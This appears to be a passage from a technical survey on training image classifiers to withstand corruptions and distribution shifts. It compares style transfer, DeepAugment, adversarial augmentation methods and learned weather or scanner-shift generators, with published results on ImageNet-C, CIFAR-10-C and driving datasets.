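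Recommended settings differ widely because researchers tune them for different goals. Jackson and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on ordinary test images from STL-10, a small dataset with 500 labelled training images for each of 10 classes. Accuracy was highest at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$) with two unaltered images for every stylized one, and even one stylized image for every 16 unaltered ones helped. StyleMixDG uses four stylized images for every unaltered one, but its networks train on game images and never have to handle them afterward, so losing accuracy on them would not matter. Settings near Jackson and colleagues' are a better starting point for a classifier that will be used mostly on ordinary photographs, while one that will be used on very different images can be trained with more stylization.

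A drop in clean accuracy is the most obvious sign that the style-transfer settings are too strong, but some loss may be unavoidable where texture helps identify a class. With random styles, Jackson and colleagues saw lower clean accuracy on ImageNet but a moderate gain on STL-10. They suggest that texture predicts the label more reliably in some datasets than in others.

Averages can hide much larger losses in single classes. In Hamscher and colleagues' experiments, full stylization with 16 cells lowered DeepLabV3+'s score for roads only from 98.0% to 96.8%, but cut the score for motorcycles from 59.7% to 33.9% and for trains from 64.7% to 35.0%. Rare classes generally lost most. Hamscher and colleagues suspect that motorcycles and bicycles become hard to tell apart once stylization covers their surfaces. On a second dataset of everyday scenes, using a single style per image lowered the score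 for sheep from 54.3% to 32.6%, but for bicycles only from 55.2% to 53.3%. This would make sense if the model recognizes sheep by their wool and bicycles by their frame and two wheels. Eisenhardt and colleagues likewise warn that stylization can erase small objects and the differences between classes that differ only in texture.

Looking at a sample of the stylized images before training is a quick way to find such problems. If a person can no longer name the object, the label is effectively wrong and the network can only memorize it. Chun and Park show several images from Stylized-ImageNet in which the object has nearly disappeared. However, preserving every edge can reduce robustness. When they replaced AdaIN with a photorealistic method that changes colors and lighting but keeps edges sharp, clean accuracy on the nine-class ImageNet rose from 93.8% to 94.1%, but accuracy on corrupted images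 fell from 65.3% to 57.0%.

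## Distorting images by perturbing an image-to-image network

Style transfer takes new colors and textures from other pictures. Researchers can also distort images with an image-to-image network, which takes an image and returns an image. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and a super-resolution network returns a sharper version. If researchers change some of the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the output still resembles the input but may have shifted colors, blur or grid-like patterns.

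*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced this approach as DeepAugment, which perturbs the network at random. Later methods search for the perturbations that most increase the classifier's errors.

### How DeepAugment distorts an image

DeepAugment uses two existing networks, a compressive autoencoder (CAE) and a super-resolution network (EDSR). It makes all its images before the classifier's training begins. For each of the two networks, the published pseudocode works as follows:

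1. Load the network's original weights and apply a random selection of operations to them, such as reversing their signs, setting them to zero, or flipping and transposing them.
2. Pass one training image through the altered network. Along the way, apply a random selection of operations to the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. These include flipping the activations, reversing the sign of a random part of them, and applying an extra activation function.
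3. Save the output image with the original label.
4. Move on to the next image. With a probability of 5%, reload the original weights and draw new weight operations first. Otherwise, keep the altered weights.

One set of altered weights is therefore used for about 20 images on average, but the distortions still differ because each image gets its own activation operations. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) count 9 kinds of operation for CAE and 17 for EDSR, including convolving the weights with random filters, in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune these operations or choose them carefully.

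Running ImageNet through both networks produces two distorted copies, and the classifier trains on these and the original images. As with Stylized-ImageNet, the distorted copies don't change during training.

The label usually still fits the distorted image because both networks are convolutional, so each part of the output depends mainly on the same part of the input. An altered filter can change the color, sharpness or texture there, but it rarely moves or reshapes the object. EDSR also has connections that carry information around its layers, so part of the image bypasses the altered weights. The object can still disappear if enough weights become zero, and the pseudocode has no step that checks for this. It is therefore worth looking at a sample of the saved images, as with stylized ones.

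### Results on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and several alternatives:

| Training method | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2 | 67.0 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepAugment, both networks | 23.3 | 60.4 |
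| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 |

*Results from Hendrycks and colleagues; lower is better in both columns.*

DeepAugment cut mCE by 16.3 points and slightly reduced clean error. Adding AugMix cut mCE by another 6.8 points but raised clean error to 24.2%, just above the baseline.

DeepAugment and AugMix work well together because they help with different corruptions. DeepAugment lowered the average corruption error for the three kinds of noise from about 82 to 49, while AugMix lowered it only to 67. AugMix was better against motion blur, zoom blur and low contrast. For zoom blur, DeepAugment lowered the error from 80 to 76, AugMix to 64, and the combination to 61. Although CAE was designed for image compression, training on its images did not lower the error for JPEG compression, which was 78 compared with 77 for ordinary training. Training on EDSR's images lowered it to 67.

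Some of the gain on noise may come from fine patterns that the two networks leave in their output. Lin and colleagues found that such patterns explained much of the noise robustness from one style-transfer method. They tested this by filtering out the finest detail and training again, which would work for DeepAugment too.

The combination also lowered the mCE of a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 66.7 to 44.5. The same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images had a higher mCE, 51.7, but a lower clean error, 17.8% compared with 20.1%. DeepAugment helped with the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, but hardly at all with test photographs of storefronts and clothing.

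DeepAugment sometimes lowers clean accuracy. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that it lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 65.1% on ImageNet, from 90.3% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.8% to 49.3% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 64.7% to 69.5% on Tiny ImageNet. In experiments by Calian and colleagues, however, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.6%. The effect evidently depends on the details of training, and may also depend on the size of the classifier. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix, clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.3%, a much larger loss than ResNet-50's.

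### Distorting images with untrained networks

CAE and EDSR had both learned from real images. To find out whether this matters, Hendrycks and colleagues built Noise2Net, a small network with random weights and no training. It passes the image through four blocks, each of which computes

$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f(x)$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $f$ is a set of random convolutions, and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. Because each block adds its distortion to its input, the original image remains part of the output.

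Noise2Net makes its images during training, drawing new weights for every batch and giving each image in the batch its own random filters. With CAE and EDSR, passing a whole batch through one altered network would distort every image in the same way, so DeepAugment processes images one at a time and saves the results.

The only published test of Noise2Net is on ImageNet-R. Error was 63.9% with ordinary training, 60.3% with EDSR, 58.5% with CAE, 57.8% with EDSR and CAE together, and 57.6% with Noise2Net alone. Using all three networks gave 56.0%.

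A generator can therefore be useful without having learned anything about images, at least for recognizing artistic renditions. Adding the distortion to the original image seems to be enough to preserve the label. Training the generator may still help, though. Noise2Net distorted each image differently every time, while the other two networks each gave it one fixed distortion, and this variety may have made up for a weaker generator. Without an ImageNet-C score, it is also unclear whether random networks match DeepAugment on noise and blur.

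### Learning the most harmful noise

Random distortions may include many that the classifier already handles well. Adversarial methods instead look for distortions that increase the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. In the simplest case, a small network learns only what noise to add to the image. Rusak and colleagues call this adversarial noise training. With $f_\theta$ for the classifier, $g_\psi$ for the noise generator and $z$ for random Gaussian noise, the objective is

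$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x + g_\psi(z)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between updating the generator's weights $\psi$ to raise the average loss $L$ on images $x$ with labels $y$ and updating the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower it.

The generator receives only Gaussian noise, not the photograph. Its four small layers change the noise's distribution, treating each pixel separately, so they can produce rare strong specks or frequent weak ones but not streaks or blobs. The generator could raise the loss simply by making the noise stronger, so Rusak and colleagues scale all its noise to the same overall size. The adversarial noise needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was typically less than half as large as the Gaussian noise needed.

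A classifier that trains only against the latest noise can forget how to handle earlier kinds. To prevent this, Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, added noise from the current generator to 30% of the images, and added noise from saved earlier generators to the other 20%. They also started a new generator three times per epoch (one pass through the training set), because a single generator could get stuck on one kind of noise.

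| Training method | Clean accuracy | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise, neighboring pixels linked | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Linked adversarial noise and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

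*Accuracy of ResNet-50 in percent, from Rusak and colleagues.*

Most of the gain came from ordinary Gaussian noise of the right strength. Learning the noise added 1.7 points on all of ImageNet-C, but only 0.6 points when the three noise corruptions were left out. Without the saved generators, accuracy on all of ImageNet-C fell to 48.9%, slightly below the result for Gaussian noise.

Linking neighboring pixels lets the generator make small flecks, which raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%. AugMix was still about 3 points better on corruptions other than noise. Adding stylized images closed that gap but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. No search over added noise can reproduce every kind of corruption.

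### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

AdversarialAugment (AdA), by Calian and colleagues, applies the same idea to image-to-image networks. It replaces DeepAugment's hand-written operations with a search for small weight changes that raise the classifier's loss. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\lVert \phi_i \rVert} \le \nu \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

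Here $c$ is the image-to-image network, $\phi$ its original weights and $\delta$ the changes to them. The maximum is inside the average, so every image gets its own worst-case distortion, whereas adversarial noise training learns one noise distribution for all images.

The condition on the right limits how far each layer can change. The size of a layer, $\lVert \phi_i \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer with only two weights, 3 and 4, has size 5. Calian and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.015 on CIFAR-10, so the change to this layer could have a size of at most 0.075. Without a limit, the search could cancel all the weights and return a blank image.

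The search begins with random changes to the weights, within the limit. Each step moves the weights in the direction that would raise the loss, then shrinks any layer's changes that exceed the limit. Calian and colleagues used 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 3 larger steps on ImageNet.

Even small weight changes sometimes ruin an image, so AdA also checks the output. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. If the distorted image $\hat{x}$ is too far from the original $x$ on this measure, AdA blends the two:

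$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat{x}$$

It chooses $\gamma$ so that the blend is approximately at the distance limit, which keeps as much of the distortion as allowed. However, SSIM measures only similarity, so it does not show whether a person could still name the object.

Calian and colleagues tried CAE, EDSR and two networks they trained themselves. One of these was a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds images from a fixed set of codes, and the other was a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels. EDSR worked best alone on CIFAR-10, while using all four worked best on ImageNet:

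| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / corruption error (%) | ImageNet: clean accuracy (%) / mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.17 / 29.37 | 74.88 / 82.40 |
| AdA | 93.37 / 15.47 | 73.20 / 75.03 |
| AugMix | 96.09 / 12.26 | 74.25 / 77.12 |
| DeepAugment | 92.60 / 11.94 | 72.25 / 73.04 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.42 / 7.99 | 71.57 / 70.05 |
| All three | 94.92 / 7.83 | 69.26 / 62.90 |

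*Results from Calian and colleagues for ResNet-50; AdA uses EDSR on CIFAR-10 and all four networks on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 corruption error is the plain average error on CIFAR-10-C.*

They trained the ImageNet classifiers on images of only 128 by 128 pixels to save computing time. This helps explain why even the baseline's mCE is higher than usual, so the 62.90 in the last row is not comparable with DeepAugment's published 53.6.

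AdA alone was worse than DeepAugment on both datasets and beat AugMix only on ImageNet. It was more useful when added to other methods. Adding it to the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowered mCE on ImageNet by 7.15 points, but also reduced clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Combining DeepAugment with AdA on EDSR alone was a better compromise, with an mCE of 65.62 and a clean accuracy of 73.60%, both better than DeepAugment achieved by itself.

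On CIFAR-10-C, adding AdA to the other two methods lowered the error by 0.16 points, which is too little to be evidence of an improvement. When Calian and colleagues trained the full combination with four other limits on the weight changes, the error was between 7.99% and 8.41%, no better than without AdA.

The choice of network matters more on small images. AdA reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.2% with CAE and 78.3% with the VQ-VAE. Both networks blur their output, and Calian and colleagues suspect that the blur badly distorts a 32-by-32-pixel image even when the weights change very little.

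### Adversarial mixing of ordinary operations

An adversarial search can also work without a second network. AugMax, by Wang and colleagues, picks its chains of operations and their strengths at random, as AugMix does, but searches for the blending weights that most raise the classifier's loss. The search covers only one weight per chain and one for the original image's share, whereas EDSR has about 1.4 million weights.

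On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax raised accuracy over AugMix by 0.9 to 3.0 points, depending on the classifier. The gain on ImageNet-C was small. With ResNet-18, mCE fell from 83.08 to 82.56, or from 69.29 to 68.47 with DeepAugment added, and clean accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Some of the gain comes from a change to the classifier. AugMax images vary so much that Wang and colleagues added a new normalization layer, which keeps separate statistics for clean and augmented images and also normalizes half the channels separately for each image. For one classifier on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 89.0% with AugMix, 89.7% with AugMix and the new layer, and 90.7% with AugMax and the new layer, so the layer alone accounts for 0.7 of the 1.7 points gained.

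### Random and adversarial search compared

Calian and colleagues compared the two kinds of search by varying the number of search steps for EDSR on CIFAR-10. With no steps, when the weights were only changed randomly within the limit, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.35%, only slightly better than the 29.37% from ordinary training. Two steps reduced it to 17.91% and four to 14.91%, but more steps did not lower it further. Error on clean images also fell, from 8.99% with no steps to 6.63% with ten.

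Random distortions can also be effective, as DeepAugment reached 11.94% without any search. Its operations change the weights far more than AdA's limit allows. Small random changes have little effect on an image, so a method needs either large random changes or a search for small harmful ones. The gain from combining DeepAugment and AdA on ImageNet suggests that they produce different distortions.

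Searching for the worst distortion also has a theoretical justification. A classifier that does well on the worst distortion in a set must also do well on any mixture of distortions from that set, while one that does well on average on DeepAugment's images may not if corruptions occur in different proportions in use. This argument holds only if the set covers the corruptions that occur in use and every distortion in it preserves the label.

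Calian and colleagues tested the first requirement by adjusting the networks' weights to turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their CIFAR-10-C versions. The average SSIM between the results and the real corrupted images was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE (1 means identical), but neither network reproduced snow or brightness changes well. The test discouraged large weight changes but did not enforce AdA's limit on them, so AdA itself may reproduce fewer of these corruptions.

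Searching also increases the risk that the label will no longer match the image, because removing the object is often the easiest way to raise the loss. Wang and colleagues found that a poorly chosen search can be worse than no search. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 scored 48.5% with ordinary training, 62.7% with AugMix and 64.0% with AugMax. When they also searched for the worst settings of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation, accuracy fell to 38.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 56.6%. They attribute this to a loss of variety. Some of the rotated and shifted images may also have become unrecognizable.

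Searching over individual pixels can also do harm. Standard adversarial training allows a tiny, separately chosen change to every pixel. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way had 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training. On fog, accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 5.8%. On CIFAR-10-C, however, Calian and colleagues found that a form of this training lowered the error from 29.4% to 17.4%, so success on small images does not reliably predict success on ImageNet.

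The time a search takes depends on what is searched. Wang and colleagues timed one epoch of training ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a single graphics card. Ordinary training took 44 minutes, AugMix 60 minutes, AugMax 88 minutes and standard adversarial training more than 10 hours. DeepAugment passes each image once through each of its two networks, and the saved images can be used to train any number of classifiers.

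AdA has to repeat its search whenever it uses an image. Each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the image-to-image network. The search also needs more memory because each image has its own set of weight changes. On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues could search for only one image at a time on each chip.

### Comparison with simpler and newer methods

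*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant direction in corruption robustness and lists newer methods that mix images in the spatial and frequency domains. However, the case for using an image-to-image network is weak on small images, where ordinary image operations work about as well. Wang and colleagues reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10-C with AugMax, which blends such operations. The results of Calian and colleagues correspond to 92.0% for DeepAugment with AugMix and 92.2% with AdA added.

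The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, and AugMax's result also depends on its new normalization layer. Still, blends of simple operations did about as well as methods that need one or more extra networks. AugMix also preserves clean accuracy better than DeepAugment on the CIFAR datasets. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports 95.6% with AugMix and 80.9% with DeepAugment on CIFAR-10, and 70.4% and 49.3% on CIFAR-100, although DeepAugment did better on Tiny ImageNet.

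On ImageNet, the case for DeepAugment is stronger than the case for AdA. Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points and hardly changed clean error, and its images need to be made only once. AdA's further gain comes from classifiers trained on lower-resolution images, and would have to be confirmed at full resolution to justify the extra computation.

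## Learning a corruption from examples of a real shift

Developers sometimes have images from the conditions in which a classifier will be used, such as snow, night or a different camera. They may be unable to train the classifier on these images directly because the images are unlabelled or show other objects, but they can still use them to train a generator, a network that makes an ordinary image look as if it came from the new condition. Passing labelled training images through the generator then produces labelled images that look as if they were taken in snow or at night.

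### Choosing how the change looks

One photograph could have many snowy versions, from a dusting to a blizzard. The generator $G(x, z)$ therefore takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ that controls how the change looks. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train the classifier on the version with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in Z}\; L\big(f_\theta(G(x, z)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

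This is the same objective as in AdA, by Calian and colleagues, except that the search is over values of $z$ in an allowed set $Z$ instead of changes to a network's weights. Robey and colleagues use a $z$ of only two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, each between −1 and 1. For some changes, $G$ is a known formula, such as a rotation by the angle $z$, and does not have to be learned.

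The maximum is hard to compute exactly, so they compare three ways of choosing $z$:

- **Random draws:** draw several values (usually three) for each image and train on all the results.
- **Worst of several draws:** draw several values (usually ten) and train only on the one that gives the highest loss.
- **Gradient search:** start from $z = 0$ and take several small steps (usually ten) in the direction that raises the loss, staying inside $Z$.

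Each method also trains on the original image.

Suppose three draws of $z$ turn a photograph of a stop sign into pictures with light, moderate and heavy snow, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. The classifier trains on all three pictures if the method uses random draws, but only on the heavy-snow picture if it uses the worst of three. A gradient search might find a fourth value of $z$ with a loss above 1.61.

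In the published pseudocode, however, the worst draw is the one with the highest total loss over the whole batch. Suppose a second photograph in the batch has losses of 1.20, 0.40 and 0.30 on its three draws. The totals for the two photographs are then 1.31, 0.91 and 1.91, so the third draw is chosen, although it has the lowest loss for the second photograph. In a batch of 64 images the totals would differ little, and the method would be close to drawing at random. Comparing the losses separately for each image would find the worst draw for every image.

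### Generators trained without matching pairs

Photographs of the same scene in sun and in snow are hard to collect, but unpaired image translation needs only a separate set of images for each condition. Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an existing method with an encoder and a decoder for each condition. Each encoder splits an image into a content code, which should describe the objects, and a style code, which should describe the weather or lighting. To add snow to a sunny picture, MUNIT keeps the content code, draws a random style code for snow, and passes both to the snow decoder. This random style code is the $z$ in $G(x, z)$.

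MUNIT's training loss encourages it to reconstruct an image from the image's own codes, and to recover the codes that produced a translated image by encoding that image. Another term rewards translated images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real snowy ones. The generator and discriminator together form a generative adversarial network (GAN). None of these terms uses class labels. If the snowy set has more stop signs than the sunny one, the generator could lower its loss by turning other signs into stop signs, so the two sets should show similar objects.

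Robey and colleagues tested two natural shifts, in brightness and contrast, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They sorted the unaltered images by these properties, trained on one end of the range, and tested on the other. They also used CURE-TSR, a set of traffic signs with simulated weather. Their comparison includes ADDA, which adapts a classifier to unlabelled images from the new condition.

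| Shift | Ordinary training | ADDA | Random draws | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, dark to bright | 30.5 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 54.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 14.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, added snow | 52.0 | 16.1 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
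| CURE-TSR, added haze | 57.2 | 49.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on the shifted condition, from Robey and colleagues.*

The gains over ordinary training are large, but the baselines are weak. ADDA did worse than ordinary training on five of these six shifts, so outperforming it is weak evidence for the method. For the first four rows, a simple formula can brighten training images or raise their contrast with much less computation, but Robey and colleagues did not compare their generators with this approach. In other experiments, color changes alone accounted for much of the benefit of stylization, so they might also account for much of the benefit here.

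The ImageNet experiments used a separate generator for each of five ImageNet-C corruptions, trained on ten classes. A ResNet-50 was then trained and tested on 50 other classes. With random draws, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightness and from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog. A generator can therefore be useful for classes it was not trained on. These scores are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C results, because each generator had learned the corruption used in the test. The comparison with AugMix is unreliable. AugMix scored 29.1% on fog, better than the generator, but its reported accuracy on snow, contrast and brightness was about 1% or less. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs.

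### Generators trained on pairs

If every ordinary image has a matching changed version, a generator can learn the change more directly. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) does this with a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder receives both images in a pair and summarizes the change as $z$. A decoder then rebuilds the changed image from $z$ and the ordinary image. A third network predicts a range of likely $z$ values from the ordinary image alone, and a penalty keeps the encoder's values close to that range. After training, the decoder can use random values from the predicted range to produce plausible changes without the encoder.

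Wong and Kolter then limit the changes to those with $z$ inside a ball:

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x, z) : \lVert z \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The vector $z$ is first centered and scaled using the third network's prediction, and its length $\lVert z \rVert$ is then calculated like the size of a layer in AdA. On CIFAR-10, half of the real corruptions had a $z$ within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters had one within 10.2. Wong and Kolter used both radii in their tests.

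They trained one generator on 12 CIFAR-10 corruptions at the highest severity and kept three others for testing:

| Training method | Clean | The 12 corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst $z$ within 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 16.8 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Generator, random draws | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
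| Generator, gradient search | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Wong and Kolter.*

AugMix did not have access to the 12 corruptions, so the fairest comparison for the generator is with training on the corrupted images. The generator improved on this by about 3 points on the 12 corruptions and by almost 5 on the unseen ones, possibly because it can also produce blends, such as an image partway between fog and blur.

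The result was different for a real change in lighting, where training directly on photographs worked better than using the generator. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting, and trained a network to label the material shown in each pixel. Accuracy under varied lighting was 37.2% after training with one fixed lighting angle, 41.5% with random draws from the generator, 41.7% with gradient search, and 45.2% with the real photographs. Both images in a matching pair show the same scene, so they share a label and can be used directly for training. A generator is therefore worth using only if it does better than training on the pairs.

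### Mixing styles within the training set

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) use the image generator StyleGAN to vary the training images, so they do not need a separate set of shifted images. StyleGAN builds an image from coarse settings, which affect features such as the pose of a face, and fine settings, which mostly affect its colors. They first search for the settings that reproduce each training image, then keep the coarse settings and replace the fine ones, which play the role of $z$. In random mixing, they draw the new fine settings at random. In adversarial mixing, they start from five random draws and use gradient search to look for settings that make the classifier fail.

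On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, a smile classifier reached 90.22% accuracy on the ordinary test images with ordinary training, 90.36% with random mixing and 92.29% with adversarial mixing, which made about a fifth fewer errors than ordinary training. On another facial attribute, random mixing lowered accuracy from 78.05% to 76.41%, while adversarial mixing raised it to 79.47%. The method assumes that fine settings do not affect the label, which is reasonable for smiles but would fail for a classifier of hair color.

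### When a search is better than random draws

Random draws work well if the generator often produces the difficult versions. Gowal and colleagues colored handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained a simple linear classifier, using StyleGAN generators that had learned from different mixtures of colors. When all three colors were equally common, random mixing reached 88.55% accuracy and adversarial mixing 85.07%. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, random mixing fell to 53.56% because it almost never drew green or blue, while adversarial mixing still reached 85.00%.

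In less extreme cases, a search adds little to average accuracy. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment, random draws and gradient search gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other on clean and corrupted images. The search helped only on the worst-case test, which used the same generator and kind of search.

Robey and colleagues also varied the number of draws and steps on SVHN's brightness shift. With one draw or one step, all three methods scored between 81.2% and 81.9%. Keeping the worst of 20 draws raised accuracy to 83.2%, while ten gradient steps lowered it to 75.7%. These scores are more than 11 points higher than those in their main comparison for the same shift, so the two experiments must differ in some way, and scores can be meaningfully compared only within each one. With a single draw, the random and worst-of-several methods are identical, yet their scores differed by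 half a point, so a gain of that size could be chance.

Random draws are a sensible starting point because they take little compute and need no gradients through the generator. A search for difficult versions is worth trying if they are rare or if failures in the worst conditions are especially serious.

### Checking the generator

A generator trained on daytime snow may never produce snow at dusk. Wong and Kolter measure such gaps on held-out image pairs. For each pair, they look for the $z$ inside the ball whose output is closest to the real changed image. The remaining error measures how well the generator covers the real change. They also average the error over random values of $z$ to check whether typical draws resemble real changes. The best-match error was 0.005 for CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting, and the average errors were 0.029 and 0.049. They prove that training the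 autoencoder well enough keeps both errors low, but note that real networks may not reach the theoretical limits.

This test requires paired images. With unpaired images, the builder can instead compare outputs for many values of $z$ with real shifted images, then measure the classifier's accuracy on a small labelled set from the new condition. Robey and colleagues saved a contrast generator at several points during training and used each version to train a classifier. The earliest version produced noise and gave almost no benefit, but accuracy on the real high-contrast images rose as the generator improved.

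The generator must also preserve the label. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, prove a simple bound on the damage from changed labels:

$$\text{accuracy on generated images} \;\ge\; \alpha - \varepsilon - \delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, $\varepsilon$ is the share of generated images whose true label has changed, and $\delta$ is the share on which the classifier's answer differs from its answer for the original. With $\alpha = 95\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, accuracy on the generated images is at least 88%. If $\varepsilon$ were 10%, this bound would fall to 80%. The bound applies to real snow only if the generated snow resembles it, so coverage and labels both need checking. People can estimate $\varepsilon$ by labelling a sample of generated images without seeing the originals.

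Training with a learned corruption can also help when the shift is more severe than the one the generator learned. In one experiment, Robey and colleagues trained generators on clear CURE-TSR images and images with mild simulated weather, then tested classifiers trained with them on severe weather. At the highest severity, accuracy on snow was 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for a classifier trained directly on labelled clear and mildly snowy images. For haze, the figures were 70.1% and 47.5%.

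A generator trained on one dataset can also help on another, though less than one trained on the second dataset itself. On CURE-TSR snow, random draws from a generator that had learned ImageNet-C's snow raised accuracy from 52.0% to 62.2%, while a generator trained on CURE-TSR's own snow raised it to 74.5%. Robey and colleagues also chained two generators to prepare for shifts that occur together, which raised accuracy on ImageNet images with both fog and low contrast from 8.4% to 23.2%.

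### Driving and medical images since 2025

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, get their pairs from a driving simulator. They record a simulated drive in clear weather and replay it with the same cars and pedestrians in fog, in rain and at night. They train a GAN mainly on these pairs and use it to translate real clear-weather photographs. The simulator has no snow, so they use a diffusion model for snowy images. They test a segmentation network on ACDC, a collection of real driving photographs, and compare the generated images with hand-coded effects such as darkening, blur and drawn raindrops.

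| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs only | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| With hand-coded effects | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| With hand-coded effects and generated images | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| With real photographs of all conditions | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

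*Mean intersection over union (mIoU) in percent, from Shapiro and colleagues.*

The generated images raised the overall score by 0.62 points beyond the hand-coded effects, but the gain came from scores in clear weather. Averaged over fog, rain, night and snow, the score was 75.2% with the generated images and 75.3% without them. Real photographs of bad weather clearly worked better than the generated images or the hand-coded effects.

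In object detection, the GAN's images gave slightly higher average precision than the hand-coded effects (33.02% versus 32.51%). Matching the simulated pairs made almost no difference in the two direct comparisons. When Shapiro and colleagues trained detectors on generated fog, rain or night alone, training on the same condition as the test images never helped most. For example, generated night images helped more in real fog (48.40%) than generated fog did (46.45%). Some of the benefit may come from more varied training images rather than from accurately copying the weather.

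Other evidence also suggests that copying the expected condition is not always best. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites a comparison on driving images in which style transfer led to better object detection in real bad weather than GAN translation or hand-coded effects did. Eisenhardt and colleagues found that styles from paintings worked better than styles from the real driving images.

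Newer generators are more realistic. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates whole driving videos between sunny and bad weather, including details such as tire splashes, while keeping the road and traffic the same. Realism alone is not evidence that training on these videos will make a classifier more robust.

In medical imaging, the shift often comes from a different scanner or hospital, and *MedShift* (2025) notes that paired datasets are rarely available. *Fine-Tuning Cycle-GAN for Domain Adaptation of MRI Images* (Usama and Althiyabi, 2026) therefore uses unpaired translation between MRI datasets and reports that it improves model performance. Preserving the label is especially important here because a generator that removes a small lesion makes a sick patient's scan look healthy.

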